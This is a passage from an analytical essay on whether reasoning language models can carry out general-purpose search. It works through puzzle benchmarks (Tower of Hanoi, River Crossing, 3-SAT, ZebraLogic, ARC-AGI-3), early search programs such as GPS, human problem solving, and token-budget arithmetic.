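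This made Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 fail at smaller sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They typically got caught in loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating the moves they had made there. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done something similar when two copies of it took turns. As the number of disks rose, the models' choices became less like those of a perfect player but also less like random ones, which suggests that they were repeating fixed patterns instead of exploring.

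This is the best evidence on the other side, because losing track of the disks and making illegal moves can't explain these failures. Unlike in Apple's test, a legal but wrong move didn't end the attempt. Every arrangement of eight disks is within 255 moves of the goal, so a model that could plan from an unfamiliar position could always recover. These models apparently couldn't, which looks like a failure to find a solution.

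It is uncertain how much this says about reasoning models, because Su and colleagues used the environment with ordinary versions of the two models and only suggested that reasoning models might behave in the same way. They ran each test once, with no more than eight disks. The growing list of past moves may have encouraged the loops, since Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models tend to repeat what is in their record, and that hiding all but the most recent turns improved their accuracy. One way to check would be to add the clockwise rule to the prompt, since success would then mean that the models had lacked a method.

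Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, gave a model the opposite kind of help. They trained a small transformer from scratch on the individual steps of the recursion. For example, the model would replace an instruction to transfer five disks from the left peg to the right with three instructions: transfer four disks to the middle peg, move the fifth disk to the right peg, and transfer the four disks on top of it. An external memory stored the instructions in a stack, and the model received only the top one.

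This system doesn't track where the disks are. A solver that follows the recursion exactly doesn't need to, because the list of unfinished instructions determines every move. The system solved puzzles with up to 20 disks. In an earlier version, the model also had to calculate where in memory to look next, and it averaged 92% on puzzles with up to 15 disks. Most of its errors were in arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and they disappeared once the researchers handled the arithmetic separately.

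Su and colleagues kept track of the disks for their models, which still failed, while Futuhi and Sturtevant kept track of the plan for theirs, which succeeded. A likely explanation is that a model writing a long list of moves loses its place in the plan, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this. Someone who knows the recursion perfectly could also lose their place, so this would be a failure of execution.

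Futuhi and Sturtevant also offer a theoretical reason to limit what the model sees. Let ε be the chance of a new mistake at each step and c the greatest chance of recovering from an earlier one. If irrelevant text doesn't build up, ε stays constant, and over a long enough task the chance of ending up wrong is at least

1 − c / (c + ε)

When every mistake is final, as in Apple's test, c is zero and failure is certain in the long run, however small ε is. If irrelevant text builds up, then in their theorem ε itself rises until the model is guessing. This describes the limit, which may be a long way off, since the very large models that Sinha and colleagues tested were still almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct record.

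As with the million-move run, humans provided the method, this time through training data. The model learned to carry out the recursion for Tower of Hanoi, so its success doesn't show that a reasoning model could discover such a method.

### Declining to write out the moves

Models may sometimes fail without really trying to write out the solution. When Goedecke gave R1 some of Apple's prompts, it began its thinking on the ten-disk puzzle by recalling the recursion and working out that the solution takes 1,023 moves. It then wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked unsuccessfully for a shortcut. With fewer disks, R1 also wrote that the task would be tedious, but went on to do it.

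Goedecke concluded that beyond eight or nine disks, the test measures whether a model can find a way to avoid working through the moves, instead of whether it can work through them. He thought this also explained why the models used fewer thinking tokens on larger puzzles, since a model that gives up early on listing the moves writes less. This is plausible for R1. If only some attempts ended this way, it would also help explain why token use varied so much between attempts at puzzles of the same size. Giving up early could also make mistakes come earlier on the largest puzzles, because a model that hasn't worked through the moves while thinking has to improvise them in its answer.

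Still, this is one person's informal test of one model, and Goedecke said he would concede if other models' reasoning looked different. His explanation also does not easily account for why Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request on larger Hanoi puzzles, even when each request was for only a few moves.

DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero gives little support to the idea that training rewards short answers, because its rewards took no account of length. The cap of 32,768 tokens put some indirect pressure on length, since an attempt that reached it before giving an answer could not earn the reward for a correct one. But a list for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens and would have fitted. Goedecke's explanation is that companies train these models on mathematics and programming, where a solution rarely consists of the same procedure repeated a thousand times. If so, he expected that further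 training or a better prompt could make a model persist. Neither possibility helps much in understanding o3-mini, whose thinking tokens fell the most.

A model that declines to list 1,023 moves may still have a correct method for producing them, so its refusal doesn't show that it failed to find a solution. Goedecke later added that the best objection he had heard was that the models also failed on the other puzzles, which have much shorter solutions. Neither tedium nor a small steady error rate can explain why a model that is nearly perfect with five disks can't get three pairs across the river.

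## Finding a solution that has to be searched for

The models in Apple's study may have failed to get three pairs across the river because they did not find a solution, which is the kind of failure premise 3 describes. A good test of the premise needs problems that no short recipe solves and whose answers stay short as the search for them gets harder. Researchers had run several such tests before Apple's paper appeared.

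### Why a short answer can be hard to find

How hard a solution is to find depends on how many options the solver has at each point (the branching), how many of them are wrong, and how long it takes to discover a wrong choice. Tower of Hanoi has up to three legal moves at each point but no dead ends, so a wrong move only loses time. Checker Jumping never has more than two legal moves, but a wrong one usually can't be repaired. The hardest puzzles for their size are tight instances, such as the River Crossing puzzles with four and five pairs, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

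Solution length doesn't measure how hard a puzzle is to solve. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks to predict the next position in each of Apple's four puzzles. Among their smaller puzzles (sizes 1 to 7), the shortest solutions average 5.9 moves for Blocks World and 3.5 for River Crossing. The better network solved 97% of the Blocks World puzzles it had not been trained on, but neither network solved any River Crossing puzzles. Mannem and colleagues point out that a solver can check a block move by looking at the top of a stack, whereas whether a crossing is legal depends on where everyone is.

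These networks have at most 124 million parameters and produce no written reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning models. They may also have failed to learn the rules of River Crossing, which is a different problem from failing to search. Still, the puzzle with shorter solutions was much harder for them.

### One search by hand

Checker Jumping with two checkers on each side is small enough to search completely. Write R for red, B for blue and a dot for the empty square. The puzzle starts at RR·BB and should end at BB·RR, which takes eight moves. Starting with a blue checker gives the mirror image of starting with a red one, so we only need to search the sequences that begin with a red slide.

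A systematic solver follows one option as far as it goes. At a dead end, it returns to the latest position with an untried option. The solver in this table always tries the red move first:

| Position | Options | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| R·RBB | red slides, or blue jumps | tries red |
| ·RRBB | none | dead end, returns to R·RBB and tries blue |
| RBR·B | red slides, or blue slides | tries red |
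| RB·RB | red jumps, or blue jumps | tries red |
| ·BRRB | blue slides | continues |
| B·RRB | none | dead end, returns to RB·RB and tries blue |
| RBBR· | red slides | continues |
| RBB·R | none | dead end, returns to RBR·B and tries blue |
| RBRB· | red jumps | continues |
| RB·BR | red jumps, or blue slides | tries red |
| ·BRBR | blue slides | continues |
| B·RBR | blue jumps | continues |
| BBR·R | red slides | continues |
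| BB·RR | | solved |

The solver visits 14 positions and hits three dead ends. Its record of past positions would have helped if it had tried blue first at RB·BR, because that move leads to RBB·R, which it had already found to be a dead end.

Suppose a solver picks moves at random, keeps no record, and starts again whenever it gets stuck. After the opening slide, the route to the solution passes three positions with two options each, only one of which is right, so each attempt has a one in eight chance of success. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 34%. With three checkers a side, the route contains eight such choices, and the chance of success per attempt falls to one in 256.

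The systematic solver can still handle a puzzle of that size. Three checkers a side and one empty square can form only 140 arrangements, so a model with 64,000 tokens could use more than 450 on each. The models Apple tested failed at about this size, even when the prompt included a search program.

A solver can also wander by forgetting a branch. If the solver in the table had overlooked the blue option at RBR·B, it would have run out of moves to try and concluded that the puzzle was impossible. This may be why o4-mini declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible.

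### How wandering fails with depth

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argued in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that reasoning models in general search in this unsystematic way. They call an exploration systematic if it follows the rules of the problem at every step, reaches a goal, and visits no unnecessary positions. A position is unnecessary if the solver could have skipped it, perhaps along with its neighbors, without breaking a rule or missing a goal or dead end. The search in the table is systematic by this definition if we let the solver return to earlier positions.

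Under this strict definition, a solver that finds the right answer but checks one dead end twice is a wanderer. A solver that correctly shows a puzzle has no solution is also a wanderer, because it never reaches a goal.

To show what wandering costs, Lu and colleagues imagine a tree of choices that is d levels deep, with two options at every point and m solutions at the bottom. At each choice, the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability q and overlooks it otherwise. It reaches a particular solution only if it keeps the right branch d − 1 times in a row. The chance of finding at least one solution, however much time the solver has, is

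1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m

For a solver that overlooks the branch it needs 10% of the time, so that q is 0.9, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

This careless solver looks nearly perfect on shallow problems with ten solutions. Its accuracy would collapse on deeper problems, even though it searches just as carelessly on both. The formula somewhat overstates accuracy on the shallow problems because it treats the solutions as independent. In a real tree, a solver that overlooks an early branch misses every solution on it.

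When a puzzle has a single solution, the formula has the same form as the one for copying out a long list of moves, with depth in place of the number of moves. So we can't tell from the shape of an accuracy curve whether a model is losing its place in a known procedure or missing branches in a search. To distinguish them, we need to use problems that rule out one of the two or read the model's reasoning.

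Lu and colleagues examined models' reasoning on problems including the 24 Game, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, at least three times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another cycled through the same two ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens. A solver that kept a reliable record of its attempts would not repeat them in these ways.

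Their measurements are less convincing. They asked six models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list all the different orderings of a list with repeated items. Every model eventually missed a growing share of the orderings as their number rose. But the test has the same weakness as Tower of Hanoi, because the task has a textbook procedure and the answer gets longer as the number of orderings rises. The letters AABBCC have 90 orderings, for example, and AABBCCDD have 2,520.

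### Logic problems near a phase transition

In a problem called 3-SAT, the answer stays short. The solver must set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition, called a clause, specifies values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

A clause with three different variables rules out one eighth of all possible assignments of true and false. Ten variables have 2^10, or 1,024, assignments, so m random clauses leave an average of 1,024 × (7/8)^m:

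| Clauses | Clauses per variable | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 71 |
| 43 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.02 |

For random problems with many variables, the chance that a solution exists drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at about 4.267 clauses per variable, a point called the phase transition. Well below it, solutions are so common that sensible guesses usually succeed. Well above it, contradictions turn up quickly and the solver can soon stop. The running time of standard solving programs peaks near the transition, where a solver may make many choices before an early one turns out to be wrong.

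Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave models about 5,000 random problems with up to ten variables. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all prompted to reason step by step, fell to about 10% accuracy near the transition. R1 was more accurate near the transition than the other four were on the easy problems. The other models did better when a larger share of the possible assignments solved the problem, as would be expected from guessing, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share.

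R1's reasoning also contained what looks very much like the search in the table. In a published example, it set variable 6 to true, worked out the consequences, and found that variable 1 would have to be both true and false. It traced the conflict to variable 6 and went back to try setting it to false. It also used rules of thumb from real solving programs, such as starting with the variables that appear most often. GPT-4o, by contrast, made one choice after another and never went back.

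I think this is the best evidence that at least one of the models in Apple's study could search, but it is also evidence that the model searched unreliably. In the same example, R1 left part of the tree unexplored and wrongly concluded that the problem had no solution. Elsewhere it checked only 47 of 48 clauses, or treated a variable as still set after backtracking and unsetting it.

Such mistakes blur premise 3's distinction between finding and execution. Searching in text is itself a long procedure, and a solver that forgets to unset a variable fails to find the solution because of an execution error. Premise 3 could therefore be true of these problems even if the model has a method of search but lacks reliable bookkeeping.

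Hazra and colleagues call R1 a "step-change in reasoning abilities". But many textbooks describe methods for solving 3-SAT, so R1 may have learned a search procedure for this one kind of problem. The problems were also small, whereas conventional programs can handle thousands of variables.

### Counting a solver's conflicts

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measured the search difficulty of each of 1,000 generated logic-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has two to six houses in a row and two to six attributes, such as name, drink and hobby, and its clues allow exactly one arrangement. N houses and M attributes can be arranged in (N!)^M ways, which is 64 for two houses with six attributes and about 1.4 × 10^17 for six houses with six attributes, although the answer never has more than 36 entries.

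The number of arrangements alone is a poor guide to difficulty. One example puzzle has three houses and three attributes, which gives 216 arrangements. According to the clues, the milk drinker is not in the second house, and the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. Nobody lives to the left of the first house, so the milk drinker must be in the third and the cook in the second. The rest follows from the remaining clues without guessing.

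The researchers therefore also solved each puzzle 32 times with Z3, a widely used solver, and counted its conflicts, the times its choices contradicted each other and it had to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only direct deduction.

Accuracy fell steeply as the number of arrangements grew:

| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | 10^10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
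| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The length of the answer can't explain this. A puzzle with two houses and six attributes has 12 entries and belongs to the easiest group. One with five houses and three attributes has only 15 entries but more than 1.7 million arrangements, which puts it in the third group, where GPT-4o solved almost nothing. R1 solved more than a quarter of the puzzles with at least ten billion arrangements, which is too many to explain by guessing. Reasoning training evidently made the models much better at finding solutions, though their accuracy still fell as the puzzles grew.

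Lin and colleagues drew 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any of them was right. In the third group, this raised the success rate from 2.5% to 49%. If GPT-4o's chance had been 2.5% per attempt on every puzzle in that group, 128 attempts would have solved about 96% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have had almost no chance of solving many of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts.

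An early version of o1, o1-preview, wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. We would expect this if it was doing some kind of search, since a harder search takes more steps. Beyond 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached its maximum capacity for reasoning, but it may also have learned in training to stop at about that length. Apple's study found a similar plateau, where thinking tokens stopped increasing well before the models reached their token limit.

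### Nine puzzles and newer models

The models in all these tests date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported a broader test with nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They kept Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping and added satisfiability problems, Sudoku, graph coloring, water jugs, Rubik's Cube and sums in which letters stand for digits. They tested six models on each kind of puzzle at several levels of difficulty and used programs to check the answers.

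GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all tasks and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Averaged over models and puzzles, accuracy fell most sharply between levels 3 and 4. On River Crossing, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable, while the other four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed from level 2 onward. GPT-5 Pro was the only model to solve every satisfiability problem up to level 6. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved any Sudoku puzzles, and only at level 1.

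GPT-5 Pro did best where solvers have to search, but it failed Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a known method, at level 4. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved that level. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that collapse on Hanoi shows how well a model can find solutions.

A constant chance of error per move produces an abrupt collapse on larger puzzles, as Utsho and colleagues' own formula for long solutions implies. This weakens their argument that such a collapse points to pattern matching because a model using a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually. The models' uneven performance across puzzles is better evidence that their abilities are narrow. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at level 6 but collapsed early on several other puzzles.

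Even that result should be interpreted cautiously. The study gives the scrambling moves as the input for Rubik's Cube, so a solver can simply undo them in reverse order. The program that checks Checker Jumping solutions accepts illegal jumps over a checker of the same color. The paper's sample solution for the water jugs, which should measure out four units, ends one pour too early. I trust the broad differences between models more than the exact level at which each one failed.

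### Planning with disguised names

The same problem can be familiar or strange depending on its wording. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used this in a well-known series of tests. Their PlanBench collection includes versions of Blocks World in which unrelated words replace the names of the actions and conditions. If "stack" becomes "dax" throughout, any plan for the original also solves the disguised version after the same word swap. The group found that language models did much worse on the disguised problems. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues titled a 2022 paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*.

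That verdict no longer holds for newer models. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested three families of models on newly written tasks based on the latest International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, while GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners in the comparison. Performance dropped when all meaningful names were disguised, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still kept up with the strongest planners.

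A conventional planner treats names as labels, so disguising them doesn't affect its performance. A drop in a model's accuracy therefore shows that the model was relying on the names. A phrase like "stack block A on block B" may have helped it recall similar solved problems from its training data. Recall is the most likely explanation if a model solves nearly all the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

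Smaller drops are harder to interpret because names carry information that a competent searcher would use. Someone who reads "truck" and "package" knows before planning anything that the package probably has to go into the truck, and general-purpose search is supposed to draw on heuristics like that. Meaningless words also make the rules easier to misread. People would surely find the disguised version harder too, but that wouldn't mean they can't plan.

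R1's work on 3-SAT shows how these explanations can mix. Hazra and colleagues also presented their problems as a menu, in which each diner likes some dishes and dislikes others, and the solver must choose dishes that satisfy everyone. R1 still backtracked and corrected itself, but its search was less organized than when it was given the clauses directly. It apparently struggled to turn the menu back into clauses. A procedure that works well in one format and badly in another isn't fully retargetable, even if it is a real search in both.

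Success on disguised problems is more informative than failure, because memorized plans are much less useful for solving them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is therefore strong evidence that it can find plans it hasn't seen, at least for the kinds of problems used in planning competitions.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, goes further by withholding the rules as well. It consists of small interactive games. The player receives no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by acting. People can solve all of the games.

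*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best score by any leading model at the time was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That figure is comparable with the earlier scores because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games.

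On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed for managing the record of earlier events. Because the model was the same in both tests, many of its errors on the standard harness must have come from how it kept track of a long series of events. The same weakness appears in R1's searches and in the long Hanoi lists. Under the definition of general-purpose search, the higher score is a result of the model and harness together.

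The foundation keeps the games used for scoring private, so models can't reach scores like these by recalling solutions. The games also have different rules and goals, so success on most of them is closer to the breadth that Wentworth's definition requires than success on any number of Hanoi puzzles. It would be hard to argue after September 2026 that the best models can solve only problems whose solutions they have seen.

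The scores don't show how the models succeed, though. A model might compare several plans before it acts, or it might have learned good habits from many similar games. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on games of the same kind. If they did, part of the rise in scores would come from practice with small puzzle games and might not carry over to scheduling a factory or planning a research project.

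The 0.5% score in March was equally ambiguous. A player in these games has to explore, infer the rules, guess the goal and remember what it has learned before it can plan. Failure at any of these keeps the score near zero, even if the player is an excellent planner.

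## How known search procedures fail as puzzles grow

According to premise 4, a system with general-purpose search would not have failed as the models did, given the same resources. We can test this against systems that certainly search. Conventional programs and people both fail on large enough puzzles, so the test is whether they would have failed on Apple's puzzles at the sizes where the models did, with 64,000 tokens to work in.

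### Combinatorial explosion

If a solver has B options at each step and a solution takes D steps, there are B^D possible sequences of steps. This growth is called a combinatorial explosion, because a few more steps can multiply the work beyond what any computer can do. Suppose a program has time to examine 3,200 sequences. The table shows the longest solution it is sure to find, and how much a doubled budget helps:

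| Average options per step | Steps with 3,200 sequences | Steps with 6,400 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 44 | 48 |

Doubling the budget lets the program search at most four steps further, and no further when each step has three options. Good heuristics help much more by cutting the number of options. But as long as the average number of options per step stays above one, the program still fails once solutions are long enough.

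The explosion is milder if the solver recognizes positions it has already reached. In Tower of Hanoi, moving the same disk twice in a row is pointless, so every other move must be of the smallest disk, which always has two pegs it could go to, and the moves in between are forced. The shortest solution for eight disks moves the smallest disk 128 times, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, sequences of that length that never move the same disk twice in a row. They all run through the same 6,561 positions, and a solver that keeps a record needs to examine each position only once, although the number of positions still triples with each added disk.

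Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs that solved problems by searching, reviewed twenty years of such work in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They concluded that better judgment about which options to try usually postpones the explosion in the size of the search without preventing it. They described theorem-proving programs that had repeatedly failed because of this explosion. The exceptions were highly structured problems. To solve AX + B = CX + D for X, for example, a program can remove the unwanted terms one by one, and the search never branches because every step brings it closer to the answer.

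Newell and Simon also warned against judging a solver by how much it searches. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred and played better. Newell and Simon thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess, but faster hardware proved them wrong about this. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion. A search method that fails with one amount of computation can therefore succeed with more.

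Premise 4 is false if it means that a general searcher would never collapse as puzzles grow, because every searcher that has to explore alternatives with a fixed budget fails at some size. The premise is plausible only if it is about particular puzzles and a particular budget.

### The General Problem Solver

The best-known early attempt at a general searcher is the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which appeared in about 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of it. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current position with the goal, picked a difference, and chose a type of action that reduces such differences. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal.

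This method suits Tower of Hanoi. With three disks, the most important difference is that the largest disk is on the left peg instead of the right. It can't move while the other two are on top of it, so the solver sets the goal of moving disk 2 to the middle peg. Disk 1 is in the way, so the next goal is to move disk 1 to the right peg. That move is legal and begins the shortest solution. A solver that always deals with the largest misplaced disk first finds the other six moves in the same way, without a wrong move.

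Means-ends analysis suits River Crossing badly. The obvious difference to reduce is the number of people who still have to cross. In the standard solution for three pairs, four people have reached the far bank after five crossings, and one complete pair is left on the near bank. Nobody can row back alone without breaking the rule about agents, so a whole pair has to return, which leaves only two people on the far bank. A solver that tries to reduce the number still to cross would tend to avoid this return trip, so it will find the solution only if it can also try the alternatives systematically. GPS could do this because it combined means-ends analysis with a form of depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves as far as it goes before trying another.

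GPS could work on many kinds of problem, but people had to describe each one to it, including the possible positions, the actions and the differences that mattered. This was hard enough to become a research topic of its own, and *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) took it up. Nearly a decade later, Newell and Simon still called how a system could construct such a description for itself an open question. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Newell (2024), after these early programs he worked increasingly on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a fully general theory of the mind.

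GPS is therefore only a partial counterexample to premise 4. It searched, it could be retargeted to new problems, and on large problems it was as vulnerable to combinatorial explosion as any program of its kind. But people did part of the work that the searcher must do by the definition of general-purpose search.

### What fits into 64,000 tokens

We can estimate how large a puzzle a model could search completely in writing. If we assume it writes down every position once and uses 20 tokens for each, a budget of 64,000 tokens covers 3,200 positions.

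Tower of Hanoi with N disks has 3^N positions, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the rules fix the order of the disks on each peg. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color has 630 positions, because the empty square can be any of nine and the four red and four blue checkers can fill the other eight in 70 ways. River Crossing with three pairs has at most 2^7, or 128, positions, because each of the six people and the boat is on one of two banks.

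| Puzzle | Positions | Tokens at 20 per position | Tokens per position that the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 128 | 2,560 | 500 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 a side | 140 | 2,800 | 457 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 243 | 4,860 | 263 |
| Checker Jumping, 4 a side | 630 | 12,600 | 101 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 2,187 | 43,740 | 29 |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 6,561 | 131,220 | 9 |

A complete search of the seven-disk puzzle fits within the model's token budget, but searching the eight-disk puzzle completely takes twice that budget. Stopping once it found the goal wouldn't help a breadth-first search, because no position is farther from the start than the goal, so the goal would be among the last positions examined.

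The last column shows how much the results depend on the assumption of 20 tokens per position. At ten tokens, a complete search with eight disks still doesn't fit. At 30 tokens, seven disks no longer fit, and at 100 tokens the limit is five. Twenty tokens is enough for a terse note, but models often write in full sentences, so the higher figures may be more realistic. Even at 100 tokens, a complete search of Checker Jumping with four a side just fits, at 63,000 tokens, and River Crossing takes 12,800.

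Most of the 128 positions counted for River Crossing break the rules. If all three agents are on one bank, the actors can be anywhere, which gives eight arrangements for each bank. If the agents are divided, every actor has to be with their own agent, which gives six more. That makes 22 legal arrangements, and since the boat can be on either bank, at most 44 legal positions.

A solver has to consider moves as well as positions. With six people on the bank, there are 21 possible boatloads, six with one person and 15 with two. A model that considered 21 boatloads from every one of the 128 positions, including the illegal ones, and used 20 tokens on each boatload would need 53,760 tokens, which is still within its budget.

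Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that models failed River Crossing at three pairs and collapsed on Checker Jumping at four checkers a side. A shortage of tokens could explain why a searcher would fail Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, but not why it would fail these two puzzles at such small sizes. The River Crossing and Checker Jumping results are therefore much better evidence than the Hanoi results that the models lacked something a general searcher would have.

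Even for Tower of Hanoi, the number of positions explains failure only by a poor searcher. A searcher that discovers or remembers the recursion doesn't need to visit thousands of positions.

Mistakes can also limit a searcher, even when its budget is large enough. Written search requires a correct record, and a mistake at any position might lose the branch that leads to the solution. Suppose a search has to handle every position correctly to succeed, which is a pessimistic assumption. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each position, a solver would get through the 44 positions of River Crossing 64% of the time, but through the 630 of Checker Jumping only 0.2% of the time. A fairly careful searcher could thus fail Checker Jumping almost every time. To fail River Crossing about 99% of the time, it would have to make a mistake at one position in ten.

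An error rate this high is possible, since Claude misapplied the rule about agents even with two pairs. But a solver that gets one position in ten wrong has trouble with the rules themselves, and it would fail with any search method. River Crossing is therefore the hardest of the failures to excuse. A later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently did not fail at it.

Blocks World shows that the models weren't relying on exhaustive search when they succeeded. N blocks can be ordered in N! ways, and each order can be divided into three stacks in (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 ways. Multiplying these gives 360 arrangements for four blocks, 2,520 for five and 20,160 for six. At 20 tokens per arrangement, a complete search fits in the token budget for five blocks but needs more than 400,000 tokens for six. DeepSeek's R1 did not collapse until 30 blocks, so it must have been exploiting the puzzle's regular pattern,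 whether or not it also did some search.

### How people do on the same puzzles

People are the clearest case of general-purpose search, since they plan trips, meetings and repairs without anyone translating the problem for them. In 1975, Simon analyzed how people might solve Tower of Hanoi and found several strategies they could come up with unaided. One is the recursive strategy, which requires remembering a stack of unfinished goals. In another, the solver looks at the pegs, finds the largest disk that is out of place, and works out what is blocking it. A third follows a fixed pattern of moves, much like the clockwise rule, and needs very little memory.

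These strategies solve the same puzzle but place very different demands on the solver, so two people with equal general ability could differ greatly in how many disks they can manage. The same person can also change strategy, since people tend to discover new ones while working on a five-disk puzzle.

Psychologists usually explain mistakes on the puzzle by the load on working memory and the appeal of moves that look right. A solver often has to resist the obvious move and instead put a disk on the target peg before it belongs there, or remove one that seems to have arrived. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted means-ends analysis as a general account of how people solve problems. He argued that it also needs a notion of strength, meaning how well established a piece of learned knowledge is, to explain why people's behavior varies and why they improve with practice.

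We can't tell from this how people would score on Apple's test, because Shojaee and colleagues didn't give the puzzles to people. The usual human version is also easier in one respect. Someone moving real disks can always see the current position, while a model writing a list of moves has to remember it or write it down. A careful person who wrote out the moves for ten disks and averaged one slip per 500 moves would get all 1,023 right only 13% of the time.

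It is fair to excuse a machine because people would fail too, at least against premise 4 in its general form. The premise rules out having general-purpose search and failing in this way. If people have general-purpose search and also fail in this way, they are a counterexample, even though they are not machines.

However, the comparison can't show that a model failed for the same reason a person would. People get tired and bored and can hold only a few items in working memory, while a model doesn't tire and can reread everything it has written. The model also received 25 attempts at each puzzle size, so some of the allowances we would make for a person don't apply to it. But a model has other handicaps, such as being unable to correct a move once it has written it in the final list.

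Human limits also explain less of a model's failure on the short puzzles. Many people have solved the three-pair crossing with a pencil or a few coins, and none of them had to examine more than 44 positions. If people using general-purpose search usually solve a puzzle, human limits don't explain why a model fails on it.

### A sharp drop in accuracy

Premise 4 includes the words "in this way", so we also have to compare the pattern of the models' failures with the pattern a limited searcher would produce. The second pattern depends on the searcher's program. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) proposed treating a problem-solving program as a theory of behavior, because it predicts exactly which problems a solver with that program will solve and how difficult each will be. Premise 4 doesn't specify a program, so we need to consider several.

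A breadth-first search limited to 3,200 positions would solve every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to seven disks and none with more. That drop is even steeper than the one in Apple's results, so a sharp collapse is not evidence that a system isn't searching.

Other search procedures decline more slowly. For example, a solver might check up to 3,200 candidates in random order on a puzzle that has one solution and three times as many candidates at each successive size. It always succeeds with 2,187 candidates, but its success rate falls to 49% with 6,561, then to 16% and 5% at the next two sizes. An accuracy curve can thus be steep or gentle depending on the order in which the solver tries its options. Execution errors without any search can also produce both shapes, so the sharpness of the collapse is almost no evidence of whether the model was searching.

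### Less thinking on harder puzzles

A simple searcher would use more tokens on each larger puzzle until it reached its limit, then use the full limit on every larger puzzle. The models Apple tested instead began to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, while they still had plenty left.

A searcher that can estimate its chances might well do this. It makes sense to go on searching only while the next stretch of work is worth more than it costs, which means that

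chance of success × value of a solution > cost of the work

Suppose 10,000 tokens cost $1 and a solution is worth $10. A solver should then use another 10,000 tokens only if they give it more than a 10% chance of success. On an easy puzzle, it has a 95% chance of finishing within the first 10,000. On a harder one, it tries the most promising ideas first, so its chance of success is 40% in the first stretch of 10,000 tokens and, if it keeps failing, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 8% in the fourth. It should give up after the third, and on average it will use about 20,000 tokens. On a very hard puzzle, where the first stretch offers a 5% chance, it shouldn't start. The solver's effort rises and then falls as the puzzles get harder, as the models' effort did.

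The breadth-first searcher for Tower of Hanoi needs 4,860 tokens for five disks, 14,580 for six and 43,740 for seven. If it can calculate in advance that eight disks need 131,220, it can predict that the search will fail and should stop after a few lines. R1 wrote that listing over a thousand moves by hand was impossible, which looks like a similar prediction, but it was wrong about the budget, which had room for six copies of the list.

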